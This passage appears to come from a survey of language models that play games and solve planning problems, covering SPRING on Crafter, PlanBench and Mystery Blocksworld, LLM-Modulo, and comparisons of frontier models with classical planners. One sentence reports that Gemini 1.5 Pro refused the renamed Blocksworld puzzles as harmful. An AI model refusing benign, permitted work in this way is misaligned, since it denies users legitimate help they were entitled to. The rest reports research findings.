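5. The ninth question asks for the best action that the player can carry out. The program looks for one of Crafter's 17 action names in the answer and performs that action. If it finds none, it performs "Do", which interacts with whatever the player is facing.

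The questions form a directed acyclic graph, which means that arrows run from each question to those that need its answer, and never in a circle. The question about the requirements for each action, for instance, needs the list of five actions. When GPT-4 answers question q at step t, its prompt contains only the answers that q depends on directly:

answer(q, t) = M(C, d(t−1), d(t), answers that q depends on, q)

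Here M is the language model. One game takes about 300 steps but can take up to 500. A 500-step game requires 4,500 queries, which cost up to $270 in 2023.

Wu and colleagues compared SPRING with agents trained by reinforcement learning, including DreamerV3, which learns its own model of the game, and PPO, a standard algorithm. The trained agents practiced for a million steps, the limit Hafner set for the benchmark.

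| Player | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 |
| SPRING with GPT-4 | 27.3% | 12.3 |
| DreamerV3 | 14.5% | 11.7 |
| DreamerV2 | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| PPO | 4.6% | 4.2 |
| Random actions | 1.6% | 2.1 |

SPRING's score is nearly twice DreamerV3's, but its reward is only 5% higher. The reward is one point for each achievement in a game, plus or minus a tenth of a point for each health point gained or lost. The score uses the percentage of games s(i) in which the player unlocks achievement i:

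S = exp( (1/22) × sum over i of ln(1 + s(i)) ) − 1

A player who unlocks the same 11 achievements in every game and never any others averages 11 per game, as does a player who unlocks each of the 22 in half of all games. The first scores √101 − 1, or about 9%, and the second scores 50%, so the score favours a player who sometimes reaches the difficult achievements. SPRING did this far more often than the trained agents, making stone pickaxes and collecting iron at over ten times their rate. These achievements need a long series of preparatory steps, which an agent exploring at random seldom completes but a reader can look up in the paper. The difference in reward, 12.3 against 11.7, is too small to establish from five games.

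To find out what each part contributed, Wu and colleagues changed one at a time:

| Version | Reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper, nine questions in a graph | 12.3 | ± 0.7 |
| One requirement deleted from the summary | 9.4 | ± 1.8 |
| Only the list of actions and their requirements | 8.2 | ± 0.2 |
| No paper | 0.5 | ± 0.2 |
| Full paper, "Let's think step by step" | 7.3 | ± 4.4 |
| Full paper, nine questions in a plain list | 4.3 | ± 3.9 |
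| Full paper, direct question about the best action | 2.4 | ± 1.3 |
| Full paper, question graph, GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 | 3.3 | ± 2.9 |

Without the paper, GPT-4 did worse than random play. Wu and colleagues attribute this to Crafter's absence from the model's training data, which OpenAI said ended in September 2021. Hafner's paper appeared that same month, so the dates alone only weakly support this explanation. The model also seems to have gotten the names of the legal actions from the summary. If so, the version without the paper lacked a list of moves as well as the rules, and the result exaggerates the value of the rules themselves.

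GPT-4 had the same paper in its context each time, yet its reward ranged from about the level of random play to 12.3, depending on how it was prompted for a move, so having the rules in context was not enough to play well. With the plain list of questions, GPT-4 would state in an early answer that mining stone required a wood pickaxe and then choose an action that ignored this. The graph helped by leaving most of the earlier answers out of each prompt. It also contains much human advice about how to play, such as checking requirements before acting, so not all of SPRING's success comes from reading the paper.

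### What a document leaves out

In the second row, the requirement deleted from the manual was that a player must stand near a table to make a wood pickaxe. GPT-4 tried to make one without a table and failed, then lost some time guessing before it worked out what was missing.

The real paper also has gaps, because Hafner was writing for researchers. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2024) note in *AgentKit* that it doesn't state, for example, how much wood a table needs, how much stone a furnace needs, or the damage and range of weapons and enemies. They think a person given only this text would also have to learn by trial and error.

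AgentKit is a toolkit for building question graphs like SPRING's, but its graphs can change during play. Its Crafter agent keeps one list of information missing from the manual and another of what it has found out. In one game, it noted that the amount of wood needed for a table was missing from the manual, then tried to place one with a single piece and failed. It gathered more wood and recorded after 11 steps that a table needs two pieces. The agent also recorded incorrectly that a stone pickaxe needs three stones, when it needs only one.

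The agent earned a reward of 12.8 over three games, about the same as the original SPRING. When SPRING was rerun with GPT-4-turbo, a newer and cheaper version of GPT-4, its reward fell from 12.3 to 7.1, so its original result depended heavily on the version of the model. The AgentKit paper suggests that GPT-4-turbo followed instructions more consistently and so got stuck where the text was incomplete, whereas the older version varied its actions enough to get past the problem by chance. The paper also reports that GPT-4-turbo was worse at spatial reasoning, but it does not test the two explanations separately.

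When the text is vague, a model fills the gaps with details from similar games. The summary lists the "necessary tool" as a requirement for the "Do" action but doesn't name the tool for each material. In a sample game printed in the SPRING paper, the model's first answer is that chopping a tree takes an axe or bare hands. One move later, its answer is that a wood pickaxe is required, which is impossible at the start because a pickaxe is made of wood. Two moves after that, it correctly answers that no tool is needed. Its answers also treat cows as a source of leather. Axes and leather exist in Minecraft but not in Crafter.

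These guesses do little harm because Crafter closely resembles Minecraft. They would do more harm in a game that looks familiar but works differently, and models do sometimes mistake a new game for one they know. People also rely on such assumptions. Du and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and others altered a video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and keys. The players explored much less effectively as a result.

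A document can also affect which goals a model pursues. SPRING never placed a stone, an achievement that random play reaches easily. According to Wu and colleagues, this was because Hafner's paper doesn't present placing stones as useful.

### Reading or remembering

A model given a game's manual may play well because it already knew the game. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, distinguish two such problems. In test data contamination, the training data include the test questions and their answers. In task contamination, they include other solved examples of the same task, so the test is no longer zero-shot or few-shot.

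Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to Vicuna, on 16 classification tasks. They compared each model with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Models beat this baseline more often on tasks published before their training data was collected than on later ones. A model fine-tuned on each task did equally well on old and new tasks, which suggests that the later ones weren't harder. The researchers also asked the models to write out training examples for each task, and the later versions of GPT-3 often could. There were 51 pairings of a model and a task in which the task was published after the model's training data was collected and the model produced no examples. The model did significantly better than the baseline in only one of them.

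They found a similar pattern on Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries. The more of Spider's examples a model reproduced word for word, the more queries it got right, with a correlation of 0.88. This doesn't prove that memory caused the success, since better models might be better at both reproducing examples and writing queries.

Li and Flanigan's study weakens the few-shot results of models from 2023 and earlier, including some of GPT-3's. It can't show that a current reasoning model would fail on a new task, because it covers only those older models and leaves out tasks known to be hard for language models, such as GSM8K.

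Hafner's Crafter paper has been public since 2021 and AgentKit's summary of the rules since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on both. If such a model plays well with the manual in its prompt, it may be using the manual or drawing on its training data about the game. Deleting or changing a rule in the text, as Wu and colleagues did, helps to tell these apart, because the change should have little effect on a model that relies on its training data.

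Another approach is to disguise the game. *Boardwalk* (2025) has models program board games from written rules. It includes obscure games, gives each a false name, renames the pieces and writes all the rules in the same format. Battleday and colleagues used new games and, in special runs, gave Gemini agents the true rules of some of them.

### Results since SPRING

*BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that runs language models on Crafter, NetHack and several other games, tested models without a specially designed question graph. OpenAI's GPT-4o made 33% progress on Crafter, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests, scoring low across the board*. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that this figure is the percentage of milestones reached, which makes about 7 of the 22 achievements. SPRING's reward of 12.3 corresponds to 12 or 13 achievements, with an older model. The two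 set-ups differ in too many ways to credit the difference solely to the paper that SPRING gives its model.

A more recent system, *ZeroHero* (November 2026), puts the knowledge into a small model's weights. It trains a randomly initialized network of 12.6 million weights on games played by a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The small network sees the screen, a list of completed achievements and its own notes, and writes its reasoning before each action. After this first stage, it averaged 8.96 achievements per game. Training then continued with reinforcement learning for up to 100 million decisions. As with ELLM, a language model's knowledge makes training easier but doesn't remove the need for it.

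Longer context windows have made SPRING's first two steps less necessary. *GPTNT* (2026) uses *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, a game in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the instructions for defusing it. The model with the instructions gets every relevant page of the 23-page manual, both as text and as an image. The harness puts these pages in the first message and keeps them there for the whole conversation. The model has to find the right passage while its partner describes the bomb, without a summary prepared in advance.

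Learning through play what a document leaves out still looks difficult for AI systems. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), AI systems repeatedly played the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. By July 2026, the researchers had seen little evidence that the systems learned from earlier games.

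## Planning when the rules are stated

A description in PDDL gives the starting state, the goal and every transition rule, including the kind of detail the Crafter paper leaves out, such as how much wood a table needs. All that remains is to find a plan. Programs called planners have done this for decades, so researchers can give a planner and a language model exactly the same task.

### How a planner searches

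PDDL describes a state as a list of facts that are currently true. An action has preconditions, which must be on the list before the player can take it, and effects, which add facts to the list or delete them. In the five-cell game, the controls swap when a player with the key presses R in cell 2 and lands on the ~ in cell 3. That move looks like this in PDDL:

```
(:action R-onto-mark-with-key
  :parameters (?from ?to)
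  :precondition (and (at ?from) (right-of ?to ?from) (marked ?to)
                     (has-key) (controls-normal))
  :effect (and (at ?to) (controls-swapped)
               (not (at ?from)) (not (controls-normal))))
```

The names with question marks stand for any two cells that satisfy the preconditions, and only cells 2 and 3 do. Before the press, the list includes (at cell2), (has-key) and (controls-normal). Afterwards it includes (at cell3), (has-key) and (controls-swapped). Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), in *PlanBench*, give the general rule. An action a is possible in a state s if s contains all of its preconditions, and the next state is then

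T(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) and add(a) are the facts that the action deletes and adds. R needs several more definitions like the one above, since its effect depends on the player's cell and on the controls. PDDL is also stricter than the game. Bumping into a wall in the game only wastes a press, but a PDDL plan is invalid if it contains a single action whose preconditions don't hold.

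Five cells, with or without the key and with normal or swapped controls, give at most 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states, of which the player can reach 14. Breadth-first search tries every action in the starting state and notes each new state that results. It then does the same from those states, skipping any it has already seen, and continues until it finds a winning state. In the notation (cell, key, controls), it finds the following:

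| Presses | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0), (3, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0), (4, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 1, 0) |
| 4 | (3, 1, 1) |
| 5 | (4, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1) |
| 6 | (5, 1, 1), which wins |

Tracing the winning state back to the start gives L G R R L L again. No shorter plan exists, since the table contains every state within five presses of the start and none of them is a winning state.

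Listing every state soon becomes impossible in larger tasks, because n independent yes-or-no facts allow up to 2^n states. Planners therefore use a heuristic, an estimate of the distance to the goal, to decide which states to explore first. A common way to estimate this distance is to ignore all delete effects. In the five-cell game, the player would then still count as being in cell 2 after moving to cell 1 for the key, and could win in five presses instead of the true six. The estimate is slightly too low, but in a large task it is much easier to compute than the true distance. Satisficing planners accept any valid plan, and can usually solve larger tasks than planners that guarantee a shortest one.

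A language model that receives the same PDDL text writes a plan one token at a time. This process doesn't keep a list of explored states or block actions whose preconditions don't hold, so the model can write an impossible plan that looks as good as a valid one. A reasoning model may write out states and try alternatives before it answers, but it can make mistakes in that text too.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) separates two kinds of reasoning that planning requires. Transition-level reasoning determines whether an action is possible and what state it produces. State-space reasoning determines which states the player can reach at all. In the five-cell game, a player who forgets the swap fails at transition-level reasoning, while one who predicts every press correctly but keeps moving between cells 1 and 2 fails at state-space reasoning.

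### Early failures and Mystery Blocksworld

PlanBench, first released in 2022, began with two standard domains. In Blocksworld, a hand moves one block at a time between stacks and a table, and it can only lift a block with nothing on top. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and airplanes carry them between cities. The benchmark's roughly 26,250 prompts cover writing plans and other tasks, such as checking a given plan or replanning after an unexpected change.

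The best-known study with these domains is *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023). It gave GPT-4 the rules and a task, sometimes with one solved example. A program called VAL then checked each plan against the PDDL rules. The Blocksworld tasks had only three to five blocks.

| Test | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, rules in English | 210 of 600 | 206 of 600 |
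| Blocksworld, rules in PDDL | 106 of 600 | 75 of 600 |
| Logistics, rules in English | 15 of 200 | 28 of 200 |
| Mystery Blocksworld, misleading names | 1 of 600 | 26 of 600 |
| Mystery Blocksworld, random names | 0 of 600 | 12 of 600 |

The study is often cited for finding that about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked on average. That average seems to include the renamed versions of Blocksworld, but GPT-4 solved about 35% of the ordinary tasks. People still did far better. Of 50 volunteers given one ordinary task each, 39 wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible.

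Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with different words. "Pickup" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and a block on the table has the property "planet". Drew McDermott introduced this kind of obfuscation to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that planners worked in any domain. Ordinary planners are unaffected because they never use the meaning of a name. GPT-4 failed almost completely, which suggested that it had been relying on familiar words and solutions. The researchers didn't test people on the renamed version, so it is unclear how much the misleading names would hinder a person. But GPT-4 did no better when the names were random strings, which have no misleading meanings.

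Several attempts to improve the models' planning had little effect. Examples that tracked the state after every action raised GPT-4's score on Mystery Blocksworld to 9%. Telling it which ordinary word each strange word stood for raised the score to 10%, according to a later paper from the same group. GPT-3 solved 20% of the test tasks after fine-tuning on 1,000 solved Blocksworld tasks. Valmeekam and colleagues also rechecked GPT-4's plans under rules without preconditions or delete effects, so that every action was always possible and nothing could be undone. About 39% of the plans still failed to reach the goal, so missed preconditions were not the only problem.

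### Adding an outside verifier

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models retrieve approximate plans instead of working them out. In their view, a planner must know the available actions and the usual ways of doing things, and must also put actions into a sequence in which no step interferes with another. They accept that models are good at supplying the knowledge. Many reports of successful planning, they say, come from tasks where the steps hardly interact or where a person quietly repairs the plan. GPT-3's household plans fit this description, since human readers rated them highly but a simulator could run few of them.

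Kambhampati and colleagues also argue from theory that a model can't be reasoning properly about hard questions, because it uses the same amount of computation on each token however hard the question is. One objection is that writing out steps adds computation. They reply that chain-of-thought prompts and step-by-step training change the original prompt or training. That is true, but today's reasoning models have had such training, so the argument no longer applies to the models people use.

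The models of the time also did not reliably check their own work. In an experiment the paper describes, GPT-4 tried to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. Its results got worse when it could criticise and revise its answers, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed a system they call LLM-Modulo, which works as a loop:

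1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. Separate programs, called critics, check it. VAL, for instance, can find the first action whose preconditions fail.
3. If a critic finds a fault, the system adds a description of the fault to the prompt and asks for another plan.
4. The system returns a plan only when every critic that checks correctness has accepted it.

Valmeekam and colleagues had already tried this on tasks that GPT-4 had failed, 50 from each domain, with up to 15 rounds of feedback. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the Blocksworld tasks and 35 of the Logistics tasks, usually after three or four rounds, but only 5 of the Mystery Blocksworld tasks. Feedback evidently helps a model that can propose plausible plans much more than one that cannot tell what the actions are for.

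If its critics are correct, an LLM-Modulo system never returns an invalid plan, though it may return no plan. The guarantee also depends on someone having written the rules down correctly for the critics. PDDL problems come with their rules already written down, but in a game with hidden rules nobody has written them for the critics to use.

### Partial gains with o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested it within a week, and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) soon added tests in the Logistics planning domain. None of these tests included a solved example.

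| Test | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld, misleading names | 52.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld, random names | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 94% |
| Logistics, random names | 52% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 23.6% |

The best earlier model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6% of the small Blocksworld tasks, and no earlier model had reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld from a plain prompt with at most one solved example. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused the Mystery Blocksworld tasks as harmful. The researchers had freshly generated the random names, so o1-preview could not have memorised those tasks word for word. Its results were therefore a serious problem for the view that language models only retrieve plans, and Valmeekam and colleagues themselves now described o1 as an approximate reasoner.

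o1-preview was still unreliable. The larger Blocksworld tasks required 20 to 40 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. It also still did much better when the tasks used familiar names. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, solved all the small tasks in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

### Frontier models against competition planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), the most thorough comparison so far, reaches a very different conclusion. It tests models on 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks are far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The current version includes models from 2026.

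Each model received the PDDL files for the domain and the task, a short checklist of common mistakes, and two solved examples. The examples came from other domains, Gripper and Logistics, so a model could learn the format from them but not how to solve the task. The models had one attempt per task and could not use tools. VAL checked every plan.

Three planners ran on the same tasks, each with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. LAMA, a standard baseline, solved 204 of the 360. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition, solved 227 and 234. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. In the table below, the third column gives the number of steps in LAMA's longest plan, and the last two give the number of tasks solved out of 45.

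| Domain | Task | Longest plan | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 1,194 | 29 | 34 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 252 | 23 | 44 |
| Floortile | Paint a floor pattern with robots | 62 | 21 | 25 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 21 | 30 | 45 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 212 | 33 | 30 |
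| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 1,438 | 45 | 36 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 860 | 22 | 15 |
| Rovers | Coordinate rovers that collect samples and images | 1,194 | 31 | 16 |

Gemini trails clearly in Miconic, Sokoban and Rovers, and slightly in Transport. Plan length may be part of the reason, since the three domains where it does worst all have very long plans. A model that makes a fatal error with probability q at each step completes a plan of n steps with probability (1 − q)^n. To succeed half the time on a plan of 1,000 steps, its error rate can be no higher than about one in 1,400 steps. Blocksworld also has long plans, but it allows a simple method that Corrêa and colleagues found Gemini often used, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from scratch. They also note that models do especially well in domains with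 repetitive actions, such as Childsnack and Spanner.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks does not make it the better choice for planning, because different planners are good at different domains and take little enough compute to run one after another. Counting only the best of the three planners in each domain gives 253 solved tasks, compared with Gemini's 245. Still, a single language model with no planning software has matched programs that specialists have refined for years, and language models improved quickly. On the same 360 tasks, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205.

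*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports an even larger advantage. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all 48 of the paper's Blocksworld tasks, while Fast Downward solved 13 within its 300-second limit. But the researchers deliberately chose tasks that would be hard for classical planners, so the result doesn't show that the model is better in general.

### Planning or recall

New tasks prevent a model from repeating a memorised answer, but the domains themselves are old. Blocksworld dates from the early 1970s, and a model may have read many solutions to it. Corrêa and colleagues therefore ran every task again with random strings in place of all the names:

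| Model | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Every model did worse when the names were random, so meaningful names still help. But the loss was only 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 41% for DeepSeek-R1. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning with random names, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

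Random names do not fully hide a domain, because the structure of the actions remains. If one object can push another along a grid but never pull it, the task is probably Sokoban. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport in this way. It could then draw on whatever it had learned about them in training, so its success in these domains is weaker evidence of planning from the rules alone.

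Gemini never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner in its reasoning. In these four domains, random names reduced the number of tasks it solved from 141 to 134, with four of the losses in Childsnack and one in each of the others. We would expect a much larger drop if Gemini had depended on recalling solutions. In the four domains it did recognise, the number fell from 104 to 97, also a loss of seven, so recognising a domain brought no visible advantage.

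Gemini attempted each task only once, so a difference of a few tasks may be chance, and it solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with ordinary ones. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, also point out that Google's public interface shows only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so the model could have recognised a domain without the summary showing it. Even so, success on 134 tasks in four domains is hard to explain by recall, especially since the tasks were new and the names meaningless.

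Bohnet and colleagues disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly by restating it as a problem about graphs, with a root in place of the table, branches in place of stacks, and actions that attach and detach nodes. The prompt did not mention blocks or gravity. Gemini 3 Pro still solved large versions, in which it had to combine pieces from dozens of branches. It started to fail at around 90 pieces and failed consistently beyond 150. On the ordinary version, it used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was. This is more consistent with working through the stacks one block at a time, as its reasoning summaries also suggest, than with recalling whole solutions.

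### Small puzzles that defeat strong models

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, obtained much worse results on a much smaller problem, the 8-puzzle. The puzzle is a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. It has 181,440 solvable arrangements, few enough for breadth-first search to handle easily, and each can be solved in at most 31 moves.

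The researchers tested GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and the small Llama 3.1 8B on 50 random puzzles. They did not let the models run code, because a short search program would solve every puzzle. Any valid solution counted, however long. GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% of the puzzles with plain instructions, 22% with three examples of step-by-step reasoning, and 30% when the examples imitated a search algorithm. No other model got above 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama mostly failed by making illegal moves, which means they had lost track of the board.

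Next, the models got up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, starting from the last valid position. In the most helpful version, the prompt named the error and gave the length of the shortest remaining solution. This raised GPT-5-Thinking's score to 68%. Its successful runs took 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens on average, and its solutions had 49 moves where 21 would have been enough.

In a final experiment, the model received the current board, its previous move and a list of legal moves, so it no longer had to work out which moves were legal. It chose one move, a program made it, and the process repeated up to 50 times. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which ended the run. GPT-5-mini usually reached the limit, making about 47 legal moves per puzzle but bringing the tiles only about six squares closer to their places.

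Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models can't plan well even when they don't have to track the legal moves. But the harness may partly explain the failures. It gave the model its previous move but not the positions it had already visited, so the model could not detect when it was about to repeat one. The model also had to make a fresh decision every time, so if it had found a good 20-move solution, it would have had to find it again after each move. The score of zero may therefore measure planning without a memory more than planning in general. The 30% result is better evidence of a weakness, because in that test the model could write a whole solution at once.

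The type of task may matter more than its size, which would help reconcile that weakness with Gemini's competition results. In Spanner, a model can collect one spanner after another without disturbing its earlier work, whereas in the 8-puzzle, moving one tile into place often means moving others out of place. Sokoban poses a similar difficulty because a badly placed box can block the way for good. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only a third of the Sokoban tasks.

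The way a task is written can also cause failures that have little to do with planning. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces Sokoban to a straight corridor with a player at one end, a goal at the other and a single box between them. The correct plan repeats one direction the right number of times. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B all did much worse once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, mainly because they miscounted. SokoBench draws the corridor as a row of identical characters, which language models count poorly. If a model has a 3% chance of miscounting at each square, it succeeds about 47% of the time with 25 squares and 5% of the time with 100. PDDL gives every location its own name, which may be why models can write valid PDDL plans of several hundred steps and still fail in a corridor.

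### Acting one step at a time

A model that loses track of the state should do better if a program tracks it. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) built such a program, PyPDDLEngine, and tested it on 102 Blocksworld tasks from the planning competition. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could use it to check the current state and the possible actions, take an action, see the result, and start over if it got stuck. The model could also review its earlier actions, which the harness in the 8-puzzle study did not allow.

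For comparison, the same model wrote complete plans. If a plan failed the check, the harness discarded it and prompted the model again with no information about the error. Each approach had 180 seconds per task.

| Approach | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | none |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, one step at a time | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, complete plans | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |

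The model solved three more tasks by acting step by step, which could easily be chance in a single run, and it used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. Göbel and colleagues think the feedback was not informative enough. Tests show a programmer what is wrong with a program, but PyPDDLEngine reported only that an action had worked and what the new state was, not whether the model was getting closer to the goal. The model gave up on six tasks because it judged them unsolvable. At least four of them were solvable, since it had solved them when writing complete plans.

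The study also found that the model's successful plans were short. On most groups of tasks that every approach solved, they were shorter than the plans from a version of Fast Downward that keeps looking for improvements until its time runs out. Göbel and colleagues suspect that the model was recalling plans, because it either produced a nearly optimal plan or failed. They would expect someone who reasons imperfectly to produce some clumsy but valid plans.

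That pattern has another possible explanation. In many Blocksworld tasks, clearing the needed blocks and then stacking them in order gives a short plan. A model that follows this method correctly gets a good plan, and one mistake makes the plan invalid, so there may be few plans that are valid but longer than necessary. Testing random names would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but Göbel and colleagues didn't do this. They acknowledge that a stronger model might behave differently.

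### Validity, plan length and cost

A language model's plan needs checking because an invalid plan can look just like a valid one. For PDDL tasks, VAL does this quickly and reliably. It is harder to know what to conclude when the model finds no plan. If the five-cell game had no key, breadth-first search would run out of new states after four, which would prove that the player can't win. A language model's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld tasks with impossible goals, and it recognised only 27 as impossible. For 54 of them, it wrote a full plan. With random names, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable tasks impossible.

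Finding the shortest plan is harder than finding any plan, and Corrêa and colleagues consider this an area where classical planners still have a decisive advantage. The evidence from Bohnet and colleagues is more favourable to language models, but it covers special cases. In their main tasks, the model has to retrieve certain blocks from different stacks and build one new stack. Every block on top of a needed block costs two actions to remove, and every needed block after the first costs two actions to place:

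shortest plan = 2 × (blocks to remove) + 2 × (needed blocks − 1)

In one task, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven other blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16. Moving a block takes two actions, so the shortest plan, which moves those ten blocks and then block 3, has 22 actions. A model can find this plan without search, since clearing one stack and then the other is optimal. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some tasks whose solutions involve more than 100 blocks. A planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the tasks within 60 seconds, because it searched through combinations that clearing the stacks in turn avoids.

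In Bohnet and colleagues' series with a growing number of needed blocks, Gemini solved about 58% of the tasks but found a shortest plan for only 21%. These totals don't quite fit their description of Gemini's plans as following the optimum almost perfectly. When each stack contained two needed blocks, so that the simple method was no longer optimal, Gemini still solved about 58% of the tasks. However, it found a shortest plan for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than the shortest possible.

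The clearest disadvantage of language models is that they cost more to run and need more hardware than classical planners. In 2024, 100 PlanBench tasks cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4, but almost nothing with the classical planner Fast Downward. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, the classical planners each used one processor core and often finished within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips.

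It takes less compute to have a language model translate the task into PDDL and leave the search to a planner. The planner's guarantee then covers only the translated task, which may differ from the real one. Monti and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on their corridors, giving it correct PDDL rules so that it only had to describe the map. Accuracy improved modestly. The model's PDDL contained formal errors in only 7 of 320 runs, but it often described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner correctly solved a different puzzle from the one intended.

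## Inferring a rule from recorded examples

A planner needs every transition rule in writing. Often there are no written rules, only a record of earlier play that shows what the player saw, what they did and what happened next. A language model can try to infer the rules from this record, but it can't test its guesses by playing the game.

### Many rules fit any record

In the winning game L G R R L L, recorded by someone who already knew the five-cell game, the player steps onto the ~ in cell 3 with the key and then moves right twice by pressing L. The controls must have swapped, but the record doesn't show why. It fits the true rule, that entering cell 3 with the key swaps the controls. It also fits a rule that the ~ swaps them with or without the key, a rule that the swap works only once per game, and a rule that the controls swap after the fourth press wherever the player is standing.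 More recordings of the same six presses would not distinguish these rules.

Even if only the player's cell, the key and the controls matter, T is a table with 20 states × 3 actions = 60 entries, and each entry could be any of the 20 states. The winning record fills in six entries, which leaves 20^54, or about 10^70, candidate tables that fit the record.

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence leaves more than one theory standing. Bayes' rule shows what decides between the theories that remain:

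p(rule | record) = p(record | rule) × p(rule) / p(record)

In a game without chance, p(record | rule) is 1 if the rule reproduces the record and 0 if it doesn't. The record therefore doesn't change the relative probabilities of the rules that reproduce it. Suppose a model starts by giving "the mark swaps the controls" a probability of 2% and the true rule, which has an extra condition about the key, a probability of 1%. Both reproduce the record, so the first is still twice as probable. The model will choose the wrong rule even though it reasoned correctly.

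In a word game from *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), the opening examples deliberately fit more than one rule. The hidden rule is a broad category such as "animal", but the examples all come from a narrower category within it. Unlike a model working from a fixed record, the player can ask about more words.

A model may answer wrongly because the recorded examples also fit another rule, or because it misread them. Most scores don't distinguish between these two causes.

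### Invented rules in familiar games

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, mixed ordinary rules with invented ones in four games:

| Game | An ordinary rule | An invented rule | What a record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Move any number of squares diagonally | Move any number of squares in a straight line, then exactly two vertically | Board size, starting positions and 10 to 12 moves |
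| Texas Hold'em | A flush beats a straight | Cards of alternating colours count as a straight | Twelve hands, with all the cards and the winner |
| Dice | A triple beats a pair | A prime total beats everything, even a triple | Twelve rolls of three dice, each marked as a win or a loss |
| Blackjack | A total of exactly 21 wins | A prime total wins, even above 21 | Twelve hands, with totals and results |

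The chess records were the most demanding. Each had eight types of piece, four with ordinary rules and four with invented ones. Jin and colleagues chose each set of four from six rules and used every combination, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 records. They also varied the size of the board. A record lists each move by its first and last square, such as m14 to o13. Each piece appears at least three times, but three moves are not much evidence for a rule with two parts.

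The prompt said that the rules were unknown and asked for a short statement of the rule that best explained the record. It also prohibited speculation and words like "perhaps", so the model could not report that several rules fit the record. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the true rule three times, and the majority verdict counted.

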